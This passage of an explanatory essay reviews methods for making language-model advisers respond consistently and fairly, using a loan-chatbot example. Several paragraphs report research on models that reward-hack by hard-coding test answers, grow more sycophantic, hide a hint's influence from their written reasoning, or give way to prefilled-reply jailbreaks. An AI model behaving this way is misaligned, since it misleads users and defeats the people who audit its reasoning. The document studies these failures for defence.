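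The internal methods were less dependable elsewhere. When users rejected a model's answers up to 20 times in a row, BCT almost eliminated responses that resembled distress, while all three internal methods made them more common. BCT also completely stopped attacks that write the first words of a compliant reply for the model, but the internal methods had almost nothing to train on. This is probably because the inserted words come after the text the two prompts share, and a language model's activations for a token can't depend on later text. A pair of loan requests that differed only in their last sentence could cause the same problem.

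### Agreement across rewordings

When a loan request can be worded formally or casually, it isn't obvious which version is the clean one that the other should match. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require that choice. It asks the model each question in 4–15 wordings and trains it to give the same answer under all of them, using the answer that more than half the wordings produced. A further loss pulls the model's responses to wordings where it is less confident towards its responses where it is most confident. The method skips questions where no answer has a majority.

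On 11 datasets, agreement between answers to different wordings rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9. An older method that pulls the answers to all wordings towards their average left agreement almost unchanged. The accuracy gain makes sense because the majority answer is often right. A narrow majority is weaker evidence, however.

Suppose ten wordings of the loan request have thresholds between 616 and 624. At a credit score of 621, six of them produce "apply now" and four produce "wait". At 619, four produce "apply now" and six produce "wait". Majority training would teach the model to switch at about 620 for all ten wordings, so nobody would miss out on a recommendation because they phrased the request casually. It would also make the advice change more abruptly with the credit score, by pushing the probability of "apply now" towards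 0% at 619 and towards 100% at 621.

Ordinary fine-tuning on many wordings has a different problem, which is that the weight changes from different wordings can partly cancel out. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, examined the gradients, which determine how each training example changes a model's weights. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings of the same example produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total change.

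Sadrieh's remedy drops some of the changes, finds the prevailing direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +3, +2 and −2 to a weight, the ordinary average is +1, but this method changes the weight by +2.5. In models whose weights were all trainable, it nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy.

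In the thesis, Sadrieh also tested an established consistency loss and found that it made answers more alike only on data resembling the training data. But when Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement was higher in 64 of 80 combinations. The results don't contradict each other, because Sadrieh did not test their method. Still, a developer can't assume that consistency learned on loan questions will carry over to medical ones.

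### Matching rates instead of answers

Training a model to copy one answer works poorly in close cases. At a credit score of 620, the loan chatbot that draws its answers at random says "apply now" half the time, so the answer chosen for it to copy could be either one. Over many similar cases, the chosen answers would split about evenly and the errors would partly cancel. But if the developer always chooses the more probable answer, the chatbot learns to say "wait" at 619 and "apply now" at 621, and its gradual response curve becomes a step.

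Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, train the model to show a behaviour equally often under both prompts. In their example, a model picks the answer that a user hinted at 40% of the time with the hint and 5% of the time without it, and training should bring the 40% down to 5%. They sample many answers to each prompt and use reinforcement learning, which makes answers with a higher reward more likely. Each answer to the altered prompt gets a reward of

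−(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where p is the rate of the behaviour under the altered prompt, p_ref is its rate under the reference prompt, and T is 1 if this answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the behaviour is recommending "apply now", and the chatbot does this 50% of the time when an applicant at 620 writes formally but 35% of the time when she writes casually. For the casual request, "apply now" gets a reward of 0.15 × 0.65 ≈ 0.10, and "wait" gets −0.15 × 0.35 ≈ −0.05. Training therefore makes "apply now" more likely until the casual rate reaches 50%, where every reward is zero. It doesn't require the chatbot to give the same answer every time in a case that really is close.

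The reference can also be the average over all wordings, so the method doesn't need a clean prompt. For advice with more than two possible answers, such as "apply now", "wait" and "see an adviser", the developer can calculate this reward for each answer and add up the results.

Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with BCT on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. They trained the models on one kind of misleading hint, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on that kind and five others. BCT worked better against the kind used in training. Against the other five, the two methods helped Llama about equally, but only rate matching clearly helped GPT OSS.

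After BCT, the models also mentioned the hint much less often in cases where it had changed their answer. BCT trains a model to copy a response written without the hint, so it penalizes any mention of the hint. Rate matching doesn't constrain the rest of the response, and it mostly preserved these mentions, though GPT OSS mentioned the trained kind of hint less often. In an advisor, a hidden influence is worse than a disclosed one. If casual phrasing still shifts the chatbot's advice but its reasoning no longer mentions the phrasing, someone checking the reasoning for bias will miss it.

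Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT. But it sampled 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 answers. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, not advice.

### Penalising only the excess

All of these methods aim for identical responses to the two prompts. That is right when one prompt is just phrased more casually, but wrong when the facts differ. A chatbot trained this way on every pair of neighbouring credit scores would end up giving everyone the same advice.

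A loss based on the Lipschitz bound can make the necessary allowance:

max(0, D(p(x), p(x′)) − L × d(x, x′)).

Here p(x) is the distribution of recommendations for case x, and D, L and d have the same meaning as in the bound. The loss is zero for pairs within the bound and, for other pairs, depends only on how far they exceed it.

The newer loan chatbot from the section on testing recommends "apply now" 27% of the time at a credit score of 615 and 73% of the time at 625, a gap of 46 percentage points. The distance between the scores is 0.05, so with L = 5 the bound allows a gap of 25 points, and the loss is 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21. The loss reaches zero if training moves the chances to 37.5% and 62.5%. A loss equal to the whole gap would reach zero only when both applicants had the same chance of being told to apply now.

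| Pair | Distance | Gap | Loss on the whole gap | Loss on the excess, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620, formal and casual | 0 | 15 points | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 615 and 625 | 0.05 | 46 points | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 600 and 640 | 0.20 | 96 points | 0.96 | 0 |

The two losses are identical at distance 0, so one formula both removes the effect of wording on the advice and limits the effect of the credit score.

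The choice of D affects how well training works. A model's probabilities depend on its margin, and near a probability p, each unit of margin changes the probability by about p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.001 at 0.1%. If a chatbot says "apply now" 0.1% of the time at 619 and 99.9% of the time at 621, the loss is close to its maximum but its gradient is close to zero, so training barely reduces the gap. The ratio-based measure that Dwork and colleagues proposed avoids this problem because the logarithm of a small probability still changes substantially with the margin.

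Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, trained small models with a close relative of this loss. For each person x, the method searches for the counterpart x′ with the largest value of

D(h(x), h(x′)) − λ × d(x, x′),

where h is the model and λ has the role of L. For an applicant at 620 and λ = 5, the newer loan chatbot's worst counterpart is at about 629, where the gap is 36 points and the allowance 22.5. Training then reduces the gap for that pair. The method also adjusts λ as it goes, raising it whenever the counterparts are on average further away than a chosen budget.

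Yurochkin and Sun add this penalty to the ordinary loss for wrong predictions, with a weight that sets how much accuracy the developer will give up. Without the ordinary loss, the model could meet the fairness condition by giving everyone the same output. Yurochkin and Sun report better fairness than several earlier methods in predicting income and occupation and in detecting toxic comments.

*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) describes an earlier method that also searches for the worst counterpart, but then trains the model to give that counterpart the original person's correct answer. This works well when two CVs differ only in the name at the top, but it could teach mistakes near a threshold. If 619 and 621 are close together and "wait" is right at 619, the model may learn to say "wait" at 621 too.

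Both papers tested classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. None of the language-model methods described above includes an allowance for distance, so it is hard to predict how well such an allowance would work in a chatbot. A search for the worst counterpart would have to produce realistic requests, not just lists of numbers. The simplest solution is probably to take pairs from a sweep and write the facts into ordinary prose.

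For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the developer could adapt the rate-matching reward by replacing the gap p − p_ref with only the part of it that exceeds L × d. With 128 answers to each prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, while the bound with L = 5 allows the rates for cases with scores two points apart to differ by only 5 percentage points. Chance would therefore cause many of the penalties for such close pairs, so pairs at least ten points apart are a better choice.

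The measure of distance between two cases also has to include any consequence that changes abruptly at the threshold, such as a carer losing her allowance. Otherwise, training would penalize correct advice.

### Bounding the whole network

It may seem simpler to build a language model that can't respond abruptly to anything. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, came close to this. They required

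‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for the whole network f and every pair of inputs. Each weight matrix can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, so they kept this factor below a limit throughout training. They then combined the limits of all the parts to get K.

Keeping K low reduced accuracy. A model with 145 million parameters and K below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required raising K to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

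Bounds grow this fast because they multiply across successive parts of the model. If each of 100 parts can at most triple a difference, the combined bound is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, even if no real input comes near it. The model with the enormous bound had small activations in practice. On one large batch of text, its largest activation was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480.

A bound on advice restricts only how the chance of a recommendation changes with the facts of a case, so it is much less restrictive than a bound on the whole network. A language model has to respond sharply to single words to write at all, because changing "France" to "Spain" changes the answer to a question about a country's capital, and "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A bound on the whole network restricts these responses too.

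The two bounds also measure distance differently. Newhouse and colleagues measure it between the numbers that represent the input, so their bound, like one based on embeddings, can allow the output to change more when the wording becomes casual than when £203 becomes £205. Even with a low K, a network's advice changes abruptly if the software always outputs the more probable answer.

Network bounds are more useful against deliberate tampering. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that were equally accurate on ordinary pictures, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other about 7,600. The classifier with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger changes designed to fool it.

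### When training makes mistakes consistent

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as the standard, so it can spread a mistake. Suppose the loan chatbot correctly uses a threshold of 620 for casual requests but uses 635, which is too high, for formal ones. BCT with formal requests as the clean prompts would raise the casual threshold to 635. The advice on casual requests would get worse, even though the flip rate between the two wordings would fall to the noise floor.

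Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods on 108 models that they had first trained to misbehave. Some had learned reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by hard-coding the answers to a test. ACT reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points and BCT by 49. Both also made models less likely to give harmful advice outside the area where they had learned to give it.

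By contrast, ACT increased sycophancy. It made models that had learned to confirm a user's wrong answer to a maths problem do so 19 points more often. BCT caused an average increase of 10 points, but the results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. Across all seven methods, only a quarter of the runs reduced sycophancy.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies and strengthens behaviour that is already steady. The sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks differed widely. Their explanation fits their measurements, though they don't consider the causal question settled. When they fine-tuned models on the models' own answers without selecting or revising them, reward hacking still fell and sycophancy hardly changed. This retraining alone may therefore explain much of the fall in reward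 hacking, while choosing and refining answers increased the sycophancy.

The increase also depended on the starting model. For the methods that generate training answers, it averaged about 20 points in Llama models without instruction tuning and was close to zero in the instruction-tuned versions. Irpan and colleagues got good results with the same techniques because their models usually behaved well on clean prompts, and their jailbreak experiments kept only prompts that the model had refused in clean form. A developer should check that the loan chatbot's threshold is in the right place before training the chatbot to apply it consistently. The training won't correct a threshold that is wrong under every wording, and the chatbot will still do very well on stability tests.

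Training can also make an advisor ignore facts. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to disregard too much and become less attentive to detail. For example, a chatbot trained to overlook emotional language might also overlook the numbness in "I'm terrified because my arm has gone numb". To prevent this, the training data should include pairs in which changing one fact should reverse the advice, like those in *DecisionPivot*. For these pairs, the developer can use a loss that penalises gaps that are too small.

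A model may also learn to respond in proportion only on cases like those in its training. If every training pair varies a credit score between 600 and 640, the chatbot may respond gradually there and remain erratic on debts or blood pressure. The developer should keep some facts, wordings and thresholds out of training and use them only for testing. Imran and colleagues also trained control models on two copies of the same clean prompt, to separate the effect of consistency from that of further training. Africa and Mani recommend repeating safety tests afterwards. In their experiments, scores for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from almost zero to an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

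### Remedies without training

Many companies can't retrain the model they use, but they can change how they use it. They can follow Xie and Alanwar's advice to judge ambiguous items one at a time, or average the probabilities over several wordings, which works better than a majority vote. The set of wordings should be the same for everybody, because if the software only paraphrases each user's request, the paraphrases of a casual request may all be casual too.

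A more thorough approach is to let the model read the case and have fixed code apply the rule. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built such a system for nurses who decide over the phone how urgently a caller needs care. A language model reads the nurse's note, picks one of 314 medical guidelines and answers the guideline's yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is vomiting blood. The questions run from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the first "yes" determines the recommendation, so the model never chooses the level of care itself.

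The researchers compared this with three other ways of using the same model, GPT-5.2, on 566 invented cases. They also ran 50 of the cases ten times each, using five broad levels of urgency:

| Method | Correct | Too urgent | Cases whose answer changed in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 20% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 26% |
| Model reads the guideline and decides | 90% | 4% | 12% |
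| Model answers the questions, code decides | 95% | 2% | 6% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from giving the model the right guideline. Fixed code added five percentage points and halved the share of cases whose answers changed between runs. The model alone got 12 of the 50 cases wrong in all ten runs, so a majority vote would not have corrected them.

The publisher of the guidelines also wrote the 566 test cases, designing each around one guideline question. The system was less accurate on two sets of cases from earlier research, getting only 41% and 58% right. Medical experts judged that these cases lacked necessary details. The system treats anything not mentioned in the note as absent, so someone who forgets to mention chest pain could get advice meant for a patient without it. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can mark a fact as unknown and ask about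 it.

Fixed code puts the jump in close cases at a known place that doctors can inspect and dispute, though it doesn't remove the jump. The model's reading of the facts can still vary. If a guideline depended on whether a fever had lasted more than three days, "since about Tuesday" could produce a yes in one run and a no in the next. Basu and Chakraborty found with GPT-5.2 that inconsistent extraction can even make flips more common.

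A rule in code also has to capture what the policy means. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) let fixed rules override a small model's decisions on 600 questions about company policies. The rules corrected 181 wrong decisions and made 137 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 59 percentage points on questions about conflicting policies but fell by 23 points on classifying risks. The correct decision for every conflict question was to send it for review, which makes the large gain less impressive. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that fixed rules should override the model only where a policy can be stated precisely.

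An operator can also send borderline cases to a person. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose this in *ClinGuard* for hospital paperwork such as referrals. When their system has to interpret unclear text and its confidence is low, it asks for a revision or passes the case to a member of staff. Wu and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious confidence cutoff of 0.9 and adjusting it according to how often staff override the system and how many near misses it catches. They have not yet tested the system in live care.

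Such a cutoff would create a lot of review work near a threshold. For the first loan chatbot, whose table of probabilities appeared at the start, the more probable answer has a chance below 90% at every score from 599 to 641. If users' credit scores have a standard deviation of 50 points around 620, about a third of them fall in this band. If most users are close cases, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the share is over 60%. Reviewing only cases where the chance is below 65% would reduce these shares to about 10% and 20%.

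Policy-as-Skill shows how a high score can mislead when judging such a system. Its best versions scored about 0.85 on a measure that combines the share of cases needing review that they caught with the share of their referrals that were necessary. An ordinary model with access to the policies scored 0.70. But 453 of the 600 cases needed review, so a system that sent every case to a person would have scored 0.86. An operator should therefore also report the share of cases sent to review, and compare the errors that reviewers correct with those they would find in a random sample of the same size.

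Review also misses cases where the model is confident when it shouldn't be. A review band of 35–65% would have caught none of the small Qwen model's conflicting grades, because the model was confident in each one. To find such cases, the operator can send for review a random sample of confident answers and any case where two wordings of the request lead to different advice.
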